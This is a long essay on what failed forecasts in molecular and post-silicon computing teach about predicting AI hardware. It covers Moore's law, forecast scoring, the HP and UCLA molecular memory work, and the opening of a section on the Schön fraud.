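# What failed forecasts in molecular and post-silicon computing teach about predicting AI hardware

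## Silicon, its proposed successors, and how a forecast is scored

Almost every digital computer runs on silicon chips, and silicon has been the semiconductor industry's main material since the late 1950s. For about as long, researchers and companies have proposed replacing it with single molecules, tubes or sheets of carbon, light, DNA or superconducting metals. The term post-silicon computing covers any proposal to compute or store data with something other than conventional silicon transistors. The historians Choi and Mody (2009) argue in *The Long History of Molecular Electronics* that nobody can understand the chip industry without knowing how these alternatives arise, how they win institutional support and why they fail.

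Many of the proposals came with dates, and enough time has passed to check them. The choice of cases matters. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) noticed that believers in long-range forecasting list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. The cases below cover molecular electronics, new memories, carbon nanotubes, graphene, and superconducting, optical and DNA computers, as well as predictions about silicon itself. Most involved a promise specific enough to check, and the successes and late arrivals get as much room as the failures.

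### Transistors, Moore's law and process nodes

A transistor is a switch. In the kind used in modern chips, current runs from a terminal called the source to one called the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, sits on top of the channel. Current flows only when a voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel. Standard logic circuits combine two complementary types of transistor, nMOS and pMOS, hence the name CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). Intel's *The Transistor, Explained* (2024) describes how a few transistors make a logic gate (unrelated to the gate terminal), fewer than 30 make a circuit that can add, and millions or billions make a processor.

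Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady pace. The original argument was about cost, though people often remember it as a claim about speed or size. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) reasoned that putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each of them cheaper, because they share the silicon and the package. With too many components, though, yield (the share of chips that work) drops and the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

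Ten years later, Moore (1975) checked his forecast in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. He estimated that complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since the single transistor of 1959. Part of the growth came from finer lines, which had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5. He then slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, describes it as self-fulfilling because the industry adopted the curve and set its engineers the task of staying on it. That complicates any praise for Moore's foresight, since his forecast was partly a plan that the industry worked to meet.

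A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, with a label such as "7 nm". The journalist Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) that this number once matched both the gate length and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation cut these lengths by 30 per cent, and since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, twice as many transistors fitted into the same area. In the mid-1990s the two lengths diverged. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, and Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates. On the industry's roadmap, a "5 nm" chip has gates 48 nm apart and wires 36 nm apart.

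This matters when someone scores a prediction. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its 2 nm process on schedule in the fourth quarter of 2025. But the new process has a transistor density only 15 per cent higher than its 3 nm-class predecessor in mixed designs, and up to 20 per cent higher in pure logic. A prediction of "2 nm chips in 2025" was therefore right, while a prediction that the next node would double density, as earlier nodes had, was wrong.

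### Why people expected a successor

For decades smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them ran no hotter. Robert Dennard explained why in the 1970s. The power a transistor uses when switching is

P = α f C V²

where α is how often it switches per clock tick, f the clock frequency, C the capacitance (how much charge each volt has to move) and V the voltage. Now divide every dimension and the voltage by some factor κ. The capacitance falls by κ, V² falls by κ², and the clock can run κ times faster, so the power per transistor falls by κ². But κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area. The heat from each square millimetre stays where it was.

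Those gains depended on the voltage continuing to fall, and it has barely fallen since the early 2000s, according to *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024). Clock speeds also stalled, and designers began leaving large parts of a chip switched off, known as "dark silicon". *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon nanotube transistors, identifies leakage as the main cause. At very small dimensions, quantum effects let current through even when the transistor is off.

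Some rival materials look better on this point. *Photonics in Flatland* (2025) reports predictions that transistors made from molybdenum disulfide, a crystal that comes in sheets a few atoms thick, should leak less than a hundredth as much as silicon ones at very small sizes. Many people therefore reason that silicon must stop improving, so something else must take over.

That sentence contains two claims, and the second doesn't follow from the first. People have repeatedly predicted when silicon's progress would end, and those predictions have their own track record. But even if transistors stop shrinking, a replacement may not be ready. *CMOS 2.0* (2025) looks past the next planned silicon design, the CFET, which stacks the two transistors of a CMOS pair on top of each other, and finds no proposed device that seems able to continue the old trend. Nanotubes and atom-thin materials might,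 but nobody has yet shown that they can. Meanwhile, chipmakers can keep improving silicon systems by stacking chips or specialising them.

The incumbent, the technology already in mass production that a newcomer has to beat, has another advantage, which Gordon Moore identified in 1965. He thought silicon would probably remain the basic material, as it still is in 2026, because so much technique had already developed around it and its oxide, and because it was abundant and fairly cheap.

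### From a single device to installed computing power

News of a post-silicon breakthrough usually concerns an early stage in a long development process. That process can be divided into six stages: a single device, a small circuit, a full chip, a pilot line, volume production and installed systems.

A single working device proves that an effect exists and can be switched on and off, but it may not prove what causes the effect. *Two-Dimensional Materials toward CMOS-Compatible Scalable Quantum Hardware* (2026) points out that many groups still peel flakes off a crystal by hand and stack them one at a time. They can't make enough comparable devices to tell whether one works well because of its design or because of the flake it was made from. Researchers call the device that gets published the "hero device".

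A small circuit shows that the output of one device can drive the next, and that a few neighbouring devices are alike enough to work together. It doesn't show whether millions of them would. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of atom-thin semiconductors, gives yields of around 99 per cent for inverters, the simplest logic circuits, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Suppose that failures are independent and that every inverter on a chip has to work. A chip with 100 inverters then has a 37 per cent chance of working (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), and one with 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. For a chip with a million inverters to work even half the time, fewer than one inverter in a million may fail. Silicon designers allow for some faults by building in spare processor cores, and the review recommends the same for atom-thin chips, but spares can't make up for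 a fault in one of every hundred parts.

A full chip shows that logic, wiring and memory can coexist in the new technology, and that at least one copy worked. It doesn't show how many copies were discarded, what each one cost, or how long the working one will last.

The next stage is a pilot line on 300 mm wafers, the large silicon discs that advanced chip factories process. Success there shows that the recipe works on industrial equipment, which many laboratory recipes would not. The usual methods for moving an atom-thin film onto a wafer are too slow for a CMOS factory, according to *Photonics in Flatland*. Growing the film on a separate wafer and bonding the two together keeps the growth heat away from the finished circuits, but the bond must be clean, aligned and reliable. A material that still comes in hand-peeled flakes is at an earlier stage than silicon was in 1965, when Moore could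 write that better yields needed only engineering effort, not fundamental research.

Volume production is routine manufacture for sale, at a stated price and failure rate. The trade outlet eeNews Europe complains that headlines about new chips don't distinguish between research, trial runs and pilot lines, and it credits TSMC with avoiding this by tying its claim of volume output to two named factories. Volume production shows that a technology can be manufactured, but not that anyone will prefer it to the incumbent, which has been getting cheaper in the meantime. For memory, the most important measure is still cost per bit, as Gurtej Sandhu of the memory maker Micron told Samuel Moore.

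Even after a chip sells, it needs a connection to memory, a building and electricity before anyone can use it. The connections to memory are already a major bottleneck. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a proposal for data centres in space, assumes that electricity supply is what limits data centres on the ground.

Six stages have five steps between them. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of going to plan, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) made the same point about a building site in *Intuitive Prediction*. Each possible delay is unlikely, but the chance of at least one is not small, and people don't intuitively multiply the probabilities.

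### Scoring a forecast

A dated forecast names a result and a time by which it should exist. Many old predictions in Muehlhauser's collection fall short of this. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. But a 1964 prediction that weather forecasts would become "reliable" between 1972 and 1988 is true or false depending on what counts as reliable.

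The simplest measure of a missed date is its slip, the number of years between the promised date and delivery. If nothing has been delivered, the slip is counted to the present. A device promised for 2010 and still missing in 2026 has a slip of 16 years so far, so an average that includes such cases is a lower bound on the final average.

There is a good reason to compare slips rather than development times. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what is known about similar cases. The similar cases form the reference class, and the base rate is how often the predicted outcome occurred among them. People lean on the details of the case and neglect the class, which is why plans run late even when their makers have been late before. The remedy is to ask "how long do such projects usually last?" A forecaster should then move from a first impression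 towards the class average, and move further the less predictable the field is. (The two authors added that nobody had yet tested their procedure systematically.)

They acknowledged that the time a new product takes to reach the market has no obvious reference class, because new products differ so much. Their solution was to compare overruns instead. A DNA computer and a graphene transistor have little in common as machines, but the people who promised them may have been unrealistic in the same way.

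Choosing the reference class is still hard. All new chip materials since 1959 would make a large class, but its members are very different from one another. Memory products backed by a factory have more in common, though there are few of them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing a class is both an art and a science, and that the method can miss outcomes that have no precedent.

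A forecast that states a probability can be scored more exactly. The usual method goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier wanted to grade rain forecasts in a way that kept forecasters from improving their scores by hedging. In its modern yes-or-no form, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Brier's own scale gives figures twice as large.

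Suppose one of ten promised products arrives. A forecaster who gave each product an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 on the one that arrived and 0.64 on each of the other nine, an average of 0.58. A forecaster who gave each a 10 per cent chance scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, an average of 0.09. A forecaster who said 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), an introduction built around football sweepstakes, gives formulas that split the 0.58 into two parts. The first, 0.09, is unavoidable for anyone who can't tell the ten products apart. The other 0.49 is the square of the gap between the 80 per cent stated and the 10 per cent that happened. That gap is a failure of calibration, which means that the stated probabilities didn't match how often the predicted things happened.

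Calibration is worth having, but the forecaster who gave every product 10 per cent is perfectly calibrated and has no idea which one will arrive. Someone who gave 60 per cent to the winner and 5 per cent to each of the rest would have a Brier score of about 0.02 and be far more useful, though less well calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns about this conflict between calibration and usefulness. A forecaster who separates the hits from the misses well can also earn a good Brier score while being overconfident, so *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) measures calibration separately.

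Luck can also affect the scores. MacKay calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten points still has a 16 per cent chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2 per cent chance over 400. The history of computing hardware is unlikely to supply 400 comparable promises, but large errors can be detected with fewer. By MacKay's bound on the role of chance, the gap between 0.58 and 0.09 is a little over two standard deviations, even with ten products. That assumes the ten are independent, and ten promises about one material would not be.

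Scoring forecasts this way requires probabilities, which most historical predictions lack. Nobody asked forecasters for them, and forecasters rarely expected anyone to check their predictions later. A company raising money also has little reason to say that its product has a 30 per cent chance of launching on time. In the exercises Muehlhauser studied, forecasters mostly gave no degree of confidence, or used words like "likely" or "possibly", which mean very different things to different readers.

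So the scorer has to decide what a bare date meant. If it was a median, the forecaster thought the product equally likely to be early or late, and half of all such products should be late even when the forecasting is perfect. If it was a best case, nearly all of them should be late, and lateness is little evidence of bad forecasting. If it was a target, it may never have been an estimate. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* separates honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters skew the numbers to get a project approved. The choice can change the score greatly. The ten promises above score 0.58 if they are read as 80 per cent predictions, but 0.25 if the dates are read as medians, which gives each promise a probability of 50 per cent.

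The scorer must also decide what counts as delivery. Suppose a company promises a new memory chip for 2010, sells a few thousand in 2013 at ten times the price of the incumbent, and closes the production line two years later. The chip was three years late if a first sale counts as delivery, but it is 16 years late so far if delivery means volume production at a competitive price.

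## Molecular electronics, 1959 to the present

Molecular electronics is the attempt to build circuits in which single molecules, or layers one molecule thick, act as the wires and switches. Choi and Mody call it the longest-lived alternative to silicon. Interest in it has risen and faded several times since the late 1950s, and the first people to use the name meant something rather different.

### From Westinghouse to 1992

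In the 1950s the MIT professor Arthur von Hippel proposed designing solid materials that would work as whole circuits, without separate parts wired together. The electrical company Westinghouse took up the idea, and EEJournal dates the start of its work with the US Air Force to 1957. A 1960 magazine article, republished by RF Cafe, describes a demonstration in which a small solid block did the job of part of a telemetry system. According to the article, circuits would become a thousand times smaller. By 1961 Westinghouse was designing a "molecular" digital computer and had set up a department to make and sell the blocks. None of this work involved single molecules. Electronic Design's retrospective *Molecular Digital Computer In Design At Westinghouse* counts the company among the early innovators in integrated circuits.

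Circuits did shrink more than a thousandfold, as promised, but this was achieved with ordinary silicon chips, and Westinghouse did not lead the chip industry. Choi and Mody attribute the programme's failure to a mismatch between a futuristic vision and what the Air Force could run, which was a step-by-step programme that had to account for its spending and keep up with silicon.

The modern meaning of "molecular electronics" dates from 1974, when Ari Aviram of IBM and the chemist Mark Ratner proposed a molecule that would act as a rectifier, a one-way valve for current. One end gives up electrons easily, the other accepts them easily, and a bridge keeps the two apart, so electrons should cross more readily in one direction than in the other. Forrest Carter of the US Naval Research Laboratory went further on paper, designing molecular wires, switches and complex logic elements. *An Overview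 of the First Half-Century of Molecular Electronics* describes his designs as remarkably visionary. Reed and Tour (2000), in *Computing With Molecules*, date the first working molecular diodes to 1997, 23 years after Aviram and Ratner's proposal.

Choi and Mody argue that molecular electronics disappointed at IBM in the 1970s and at the Naval Research Laboratory in the 1980s because its charismatic champion at each organisation never won enough internal support to make it a mainstream technology. In 1992 the theoretical biologist John Hopfield said that the field suffered from "an excess of imagination and a deficiency of accomplishment".

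That same year Robert Keyes of IBM made the more specific criticism that people who propose new devices often overlook how much a large computer differs from a laboratory. Keyes, quoted in Mody's *The Diverse Ecology of Electronic Materials*, pointed out that many devices had been candidates but only the relay, the vacuum tube and the transistor had ever formed the basis of large computing systems. According to Mody, Keyes's colleague Rolf Landauer argued that weak proposals survive for so long because their promoters advertise the advantages loudly, while the people who can see the shortcomings have little reason to speak up until late.

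### A computer designed to be faulty

The next attempt produced most of the forecasts with specific dates. In 1995 the chemist R. Stanley Williams left the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to start a basic research laboratory at Hewlett-Packard (HP). He then worked with James Heath, a chemist still at UCLA, and Philip Kuekes, an HP computer architect. In MIT Technology Review's interview *Computing After Silicon* (1999), Williams complained that most researchers were making a single brick and hoping to find a building for it later. The HP group had started with a design for the whole computer.

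The drawing showed a crossbar, in which one set of parallel wires lies across another at right angles, with a thin layer of molecules between them. Every crossing is a switch, so the layout needs few wires for many switches. Laying 400 wires across another 400 gives 160,000. The layout also suits chemists, who can't easily make the intricate patterns of a processor but are good at making repeating structures.

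Those structures contain mistakes, and to handle them the group borrowed from Teramac, a computer HP had built in the early 1990s out of cheap, faulty silicon parts. According to *Wires, switches, and wiring* (Heath, 2000), Teramac had nearly a quarter of a million hardware defects, any one of which would have disabled a Pentium processor. A second computer sent test signals through Teramac, listed the good and bad parts, and loaded a design that used only the good ones. Teramac's clock ran at just 1 MHz, but it performed a trillion logical operations a second because so many of its parts worked at once.

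This tolerance requires extra wiring. The number of outside connections needed by a block of n components grows as nᵖ, according to a rule of thumb named after Richard Rent of IBM. Heath puts p at 0.5 for a perfect layout, 0.6 to 0.65 for human designs, and 0.7 or more for a circuit that has to route around defects. For a block of a million components, raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 quadruples the connections. Finding and loading a working configuration also took a lot of time, and Williams conceded that a desktop Teramac was not yet economically viable.

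Teramac was good evidence that a computer can work around faults that stay where they are, but weaker evidence for a molecular computer. A map of the defects is of little use if switches keep failing after it is made. Teramac also used silicon transistors, which can amplify a signal. A molecule with a wire at each end can't, so the signal fades as it passes from one switch to the next.

### The logic gates of July 1999

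The group's switches were rotaxanes, a family of molecules that the chemist Fraser Stoddart had spent nearly 20 years developing. A rotaxane looks like a barbell with a ring around the bar, and the ends are too big for the ring to come off.

Current crosses such a layer by tunnelling, a quantum effect in which electrons pass through a barrier they don't have the energy to climb. Tunnelling is extremely sensitive to the state of the molecule. In Heath's example, the experimenter measures the resistance near zero volts, applies one volt to strip electrons from the molecule, and measures again near zero. If the resistance has changed a great deal, the junction has stored a bit.

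The difficulty is keeping the molecule from returning to its old state as soon as the voltage drops. Heath described two solutions. The chemist can make the change irreversible, but then the switch works only once. Or the chemist can find a molecule that must change shape to switch, so that an energy barrier keeps it from reverting.

In July 1999 Collier, Wong and colleagues reported, in *Electronically configurable molecular-based logic gates*, junctions that started out closed and that an oxidising voltage opened permanently. They made simple logic gates by choosing which junctions to open. Heath acknowledged that nothing about the rotaxanes they used suggested that the molecules would have two stable states. Reed and Tour, who worked on a rival design, said each switch contained well over a million molecules, though they still thought the logic gate was of fundamental significance.

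A switch that works only once can hold a fixed program or permanent data, but it can't serve as working memory. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, reported that by August 2000 the UCLA group had a molecular switch it could turn on, off and on again.

### "In about a decade"

The forecasts accompanied the first gates, which could be used only once. Heath told the Los Angeles Times for *Molecular Computer Takes a Major Stride* that a device the size of a grain of sand could potentially have "the computational power of 100 workstations", and he hoped to get there "in about a decade", which meant 2009. As of 2026, nobody has built such a machine, so the forecast is 17 years late. "Potentially" and "hopeful" sound more like a best case than a median forecast, but 17 years is still a long delay for a ten-year forecast.

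Williams was more precise, saying that the HP group hoped to use chemistry to assemble a working 16-bit memory within two years, in a square 100 nanometres on a side. He thought an entire computer made by chemical processes was ten years away "if everything goes well", and that even then its circuits would be fairly simple.

Heath gave the most spectacular number when he said that such a computer could be about 100 billion times as energy-efficient as a Pentium, according to *Research takes giant leap for chip-kind* in The Irish Times. Markoff (1999), in the New York Times article *Tiniest Circuits Hold Prospect of Explosive Computer Speeds*, applied the same number to speed instead, describing a step toward computers 100 billion times as fast as the best personal computers.

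The energy claim had some physics behind it. Landauer had shown that an ordinary computer must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit operation, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and only a very slow operation can approach it. Heath used Richard Feynman's formula, in which power rises in proportion to the number of operations running in parallel but with the square of the clock speed. Many slow switches therefore use less power than a few fast ones. Heath concluded that 10¹⁸ bit operations per second for one watt was not unrealistic. That is 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, about 350 times Landauer's minimum.

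The factor of 100 billion is harder to explain. Reed and Tour describe a leading processor of the time as having 10 million transistors, running at half a billion cycles a second and giving off almost 100 watts. Each cycle therefore uses about 2 × 10⁻⁷ joules. Dividing that by 10⁻¹⁸ joules for one bit operation gives 200 billion, which is close to Heath's number. But this compares one bit operation with everything that 10 million transistors do in a cycle. Dividing the processor's energy among its transistors reduces the molecular switch's advantage to a factor of 20,000, or 200,000 if only a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle.

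Reed and Tour's estimate was similar. They calculated from the heat a molecule must give off that designers could pack in roughly 100,000 times as many molecular devices as silicon transistors. If the figure of 100 billion did arise in this way, it was about a million times too high, even for a molecular computer that worked perfectly.

### Companies, grants and a 64-bit memory

Within months of the HP and UCLA announcement, Mark Reed, an engineer at Yale, and James Tour, a chemist at Rice University, reported a reversible switch. It consisted of about 1,000 molecules between two metal contacts in a hole 30 nanometres wide, and it passed over 1,000 times as much current when on as when off. A modified version held a bit for nearly ten minutes, while an ordinary DRAM cell loses its bit within milliseconds unless the chip refreshes it.

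In December 1999, Reed, Tour and several colleagues incorporated Molecular Electronics Corp. Its executives had no working prototype, but they told the New York Times that they believed they had overcome all the difficult research obstacles and could build working models in 18 to 24 months (Markoff 2000, *Molecular Structure Used in Circuit System*). That put the deadline at March 2002.

Three months after that interview, Reed and Tour published an article with a very different tone. They wrote that it was too early to say whether anyone would ever manage to fix billions of molecular devices in place and connect them. Nobody had found the molecular equivalent of a transistor, with a third terminal to control the current and the ability to amplify. They called some of the obstacles "fundamental". This is hard to reconcile with a company that had solved all the difficult problems. Part of the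 gap may be because the executives were talking about a first product, possibly a simple memory, and the article was about full computers. The difference in audience may explain the rest, since the company had private investors and the article was for general readers of science.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was the main funder. Kwan Kwok of DARPA and James Ellenbogen of the research organisation MITRE called its "Moletronics" programme a major force behind the field's advances, though this was in part praise for Kwok's own employer. HP received a four-year grant of $12.5 million, passed about half of it to university partners, and matched the funding. This was a small investment for a firm of HP's size. MIT Technology Review's *Reinventing the Transistor* (2003) describes a laboratory with shortages in the coffee room and improvised equipment. HP's chief strategy officer, Shane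 Robison, considered the project a long shot and thought that Williams's best quality was probably "eternal optimism". Such optimism is useful for leading a long shot but is a poor quality in a forecaster, and Williams was both leading the project and forecasting its results.

In 2002 the HP group announced a 64-bit memory one micrometre square, in which eight wires crossed eight others with rotaxanes at the crossings. HP called it the densest electronically addressable memory yet reported, with more than ten times the bit density of silicon memory chips. According to IndustryWeek's *Technologies Of The Year*, Williams expected the first products, which might replace flash memory, in five to ten years. By 2003 Williams was sure that the group had "picked the winner" and that Moore's law would continue for another 50 years.

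In 1999, Williams hoped to have 16 bits in a square 100 nanometres across by 2001. The 64-bit memory of 2002 had four times as many bits in 100 times the area, so each bit took up 25 times as much space as he had hoped. His group also stamped the wires with a mould, although the forecast was for chemical assembly. The laboratory delivered a working memory only a year late, but it missed the forecast on density, which was the reason for using molecules.

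### What was doing the switching?

The journal Science named molecular-scale circuits its Breakthrough of the Year for 2001. In October 2003 it ran a news story headlined "Next-generation technology hits an early midlife crisis". Between the two, an inquiry found that Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs, whose molecular transistors were among the most celebrated results, had committed fraud. There were also doubts about honest research, and some of the best evidence for them came from inside HP.

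Duncan Stewart, a physicist in Williams's group, had spent six months testing a plain hydrocarbon, a chain of 18 carbon atoms with hydrogen around them. It had no ring that could move and, in theory, no interesting electronic properties, but it still switched. Richter and Stewart (2003), in *Metrology for Molecular Electronics*, reported controllable switching in a crossbar made with eicosanoic acid, another simple chain molecule. The effect required molecules in the sample, but a layer of molecules can be necessary without being the switch, for instance if it only holds two pieces of metal the right distance apart.

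One possible cause of the apparent switching was the contact between the molecule and the electrode. Many experimenters attached their molecules to gold through a sulphur atom. If such a contact breaks and re-forms at random, the current jumps between two levels, much as it would in a switch. The HP theorist Alex Bratkovsky said that the signal could disappear and come back depending on the molecule's position, and that the group had disregarded this "for quite a while". Nobody could yet control the position, so results differed between laboratories, including for the type of molecule that Yale and Rice had used. Heath and Ratner (2003) gave DNA as an example in *Molecular Electronics*. Within two years, reputable journals had reported that it was an insulator, a semiconductor, a metal and a superconductor.

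The other possible cause of the switching was the metal. HP's devices had a top electrode of titanium, and researchers had assumed that the titanium formed a layer of carbide a few atoms thick where it touched the molecules. A group peeled finished devices apart in a vacuum and analysed the exposed surfaces. *Electronic switching in nanoscale titanium oxide devices* reports that under many conditions the titanium had instead formed a layer of oxide several nanometres thick, and that this oxide was responsible for the switching.

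An earlier talk by Stewart had suggested the same thing. If the molecules were switching, the current should change across the whole junction, because they cover all of it. But *Electronic Conduction and Switching in Metal / Molecule / Metal Structures* found that one or two channels, each less than 30 nanometres across, accounted for most of the effect.

At least some of the switching that HP had attributed to molecules had another cause. The measurements were real, but the group had explained them wrongly, and the forecasts depended on that explanation. If a ring moving along a bar stored the bit, chemists could improve the memory by designing a better molecule and could, in principle, shrink it to a single molecule. Neither follows if the bit is stored in a film of titanium oxide. HP went on to develop the oxide as a device in its own right, the memristor.

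The researchers had replied to the news coverage well before this was settled. *More on Molecular Electronics* (2004), a letter to Science, objected to the impression that the field had stalled and then revived, and insisted that progress was continuous and "accelerating dramatically". *Whence Molecular Electronics?* (2004), a more careful reply later that year whose signatories included Heath and Stoddart, conceded that some claims might have been exaggerated but called the talk of a crisis premature. It pointed out that 25 years of measurements had largely confirmed a prediction that the tunnelling current falls exponentially as the molecule gets longer. Experiments had also confirmed Aviram and Ratner's rectifier.

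This was a fair defence of the science but a weak defence of the forecasts, which were about computers. A rectifier is a single device, the first of the six stages between an effect and installed computing power. A circuit also needs gain, the ability to turn a weak signal into a strong one. In 2003, MIT Technology Review called this a problem with no demonstrated solution. HP solved part of it in 2005 with a "crossbar latch" that could restore and invert a signal.

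Heath, too, had become more cautious. In May 2003, more than a year after Molecular Electronics Corp.'s deadline, he and Ratner wrote that nobody had tested any molecular logic or memory device for reliability or temperature stability. They suggested viewing many of the computing goals as "drivers" that steer the research and reveal the hard problems. On that view, "in about a decade", which newspapers had reported as a hope four years earlier, was a target rather than an estimate.

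Some researchers expected molecular electronics to take longer from the start. In November 2003 Mark Hersam, whose group at Northwestern University had just found an unusual electrical effect in an organic molecule, estimated that molecular computer circuits would take 20 to 30 years. He told The Daily Northwestern (2003) that nobody can replace a multibillion-dollar industry overnight and that any new technology would have to be compatible with the old one.

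### The memory of 2007 and the chips of 2020

The field's largest circuit came from Heath, by then at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and Stoddart. *A 160-kilobit molecular electronic memory patterned at 10¹¹ bits per square centimetre* (Green, Choi and colleagues, 2007) describes a grid of 400 wires laid across another 400, with a layer of rotaxanes in between, this time of a type with two stable states. The wires were 33 nanometres apart from centre to centre, so each bit occupied about 0.0011 square micrometres and the whole grid was 13 micrometres wide. About 300 molecules were at each crossing, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Molecular memory breakthrough using nanowires*.

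In five years the field had gone from 64 bits to 160,000, which is rapid progress by any standard. (Even so, each bit still took up about 1.8 times the area that Williams had hoped to reach by 2001.)

The circuit had many defects. The team dealt with them much as Teramac's builders had, by testing the bits, recording the bad ones and using software to store data only in the good ones. This worked, but the claimed density of 10¹¹ per square centimetre is the number of crossings, not usable bits. If half the bits fail, the usable density is halved. Scientific American's *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled* added that the prototype was less stable and less reliable than commercial memory. The materials also raised a question, because the upper wires were titanium, the metal under suspicion at HP, although the lower ones were silicon and the team credited the rotaxanes with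 storing the data.

Reports differed on how much denser the new device was than silicon memory. Scientific American said it was at least ten times as dense as conventional chips, while MIT Technology Review (2007) said it was 100 times as dense as existing memory. The paper gives the area of a DRAM cell of the time as 0.0408 square micrometres, which would make the new device 37 times as dense.

The paper also described the density it reported as roughly that of the DRAM projected for 2020. That year has passed, so we can now check the projection against actual DRAM.

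The projection was too optimistic about silicon DRAM. The smallest cells on sale in 2020 covered roughly 0.002 square micrometres, nearly twice the area of the molecular ones. A whole DRAM chip, including the circuits around the cells, stored around 3 × 10¹⁰ bits per square centimetre, about a third of the figure for the 2007 grid. On density alone, the molecular memory was still ahead of commercial DRAM 13 years later.

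By 2020 flash memory manufacturers were stacking more than 100 layers of cells and storing three or four bits in each, and their densest chips held around 10¹² bits per square centimetre. That is ten times the density of the molecular memory, and about the highest density it could have reached. Jonathan Green, one of the lead authors, said in 2007 that the team could reach nearly 1,000 gigabits per square centimetre, but that beyond this "you begin to run out of molecules", as Caltech reported.

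Flash is slower than DRAM and can't replace it, but it is the right comparison for HP's forecast because Williams had expected molecules to replace flash first. Flash makers reached the forecast density by stacking cells in layers, with cells much larger than a rotaxane junction. A comparison based on wire spacing in a flat grid couldn't account for that stacking.

These comparisons are between a laboratory demonstration and products in volume production. The 2007 grid held 20 kilobytes. A common DRAM chip in 2020 held about 100,000 times as much, every bit of which had to work for years. Heath said the aim was to develop a way of manufacturing at molecular dimensions, never just to make a memory circuit. The project did rather well by that standard.

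### The field in 2026

No company sells a molecular processor or a molecular memory chip. The latest date Williams gave for a first product was 2012, which is now 14 years past. Hersam's forecast of 20 to 30 years gives a date between 2023 and 2033. It is the most cautious of these forecasts and the only one that could still come true on time.

Heat is one of the main obstacles. Nanowerk (2026) reports that organic molecules break down above 200 °C, while standard chipmaking includes steps at 300 to 600 °C. The proposed solution is to finish the conventional wiring first and add the molecules in the last stages. A molecular device would then be added to a silicon chip and depend on the silicon industry for everything underneath it. HP's Williams described a similar approach in 2002, layering molecular switches on top of ordinary silicon.

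Chemists have also made progress on putting molecules in the right place, the problem that Reed and Tour said might never be solved. In a technique called DNA origami, they fold a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape using many short strands, then attach components at chosen points on it. This can position components to within about a nanometre, but it can't yet connect billions of them.

Current molecular-electronics work on computing focuses more on molecular memristors than on replacing the processor. A memristor's resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, which might make these devices suitable for brain-inspired computing. ChemistryViews describes one made from a catenane, a molecule of two interlocked rings, that survived at least 1,000 cycles of writing and erasing. A DRAM chip rewrites each of its cells that many times in about a minute to keep the data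 from fading. One electrode in the catenane device is coated with gallium oxide. Given the earlier trouble with titanium oxide, anyone assessing the device would want to see it tested without the catenane.

The most promising uses of molecular electronics may lie outside computing. Heath and Ratner wrote in 2003 that if anyone did build a good molecular computer, computing might not be the most useful result. They suggested dense arrays of single-molecule sensors and connections to living tissue, and the Caltech team also hoped for very sensitive chemical and biological sensors. A sensor is an easier target than a processor because it can be useful with far fewer working devices. It also uses molecules to recognise and bind to other molecules, which they do well and silicon does poorly.

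## The Schön fraud and later hardware claims that were retracted or refuted

The most striking results of the molecular-electronics boom came from Jan Hendrik Schön, a German physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey. In September 2002 an inquiry found that he had fabricated and falsified data. Fraud could explain a missed forecast simply, because the device it depended on never existed. But a quantum-computing result from Delft in the Netherlands and a supposed superconductor from Seoul later collapsed without any finding of fraud.

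### Schön's claims, 1998 to 2001

Bell Labs hired Schön in 1998 to study how charge moves through carbon-based crystals. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes his method as building a transistor on top of the crystal. A thin layer of aluminium oxide separated the crystal from a gate, and a voltage on the gate drew charge to the crystal's surface. Chemists usually change a material's conductivity by adding impurities. The gate changed it electrically instead, and a strong enough field might turn an insulator into a metal, or even into a superconductor, which carries current with no resistance.

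The experiments required an oxide that could withstand such a field. Schön deposited it himself on a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany. He started while waiting for a US visa and continued after he moved.

From early 2000, Schön reported a rapid series of discoveries. Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight* lists a tetracene laser, superconductivity in several organic materials, and a form of carbon that became superconducting at 117 kelvin (−156 °C). He published more than 60 papers in about two and a half years.

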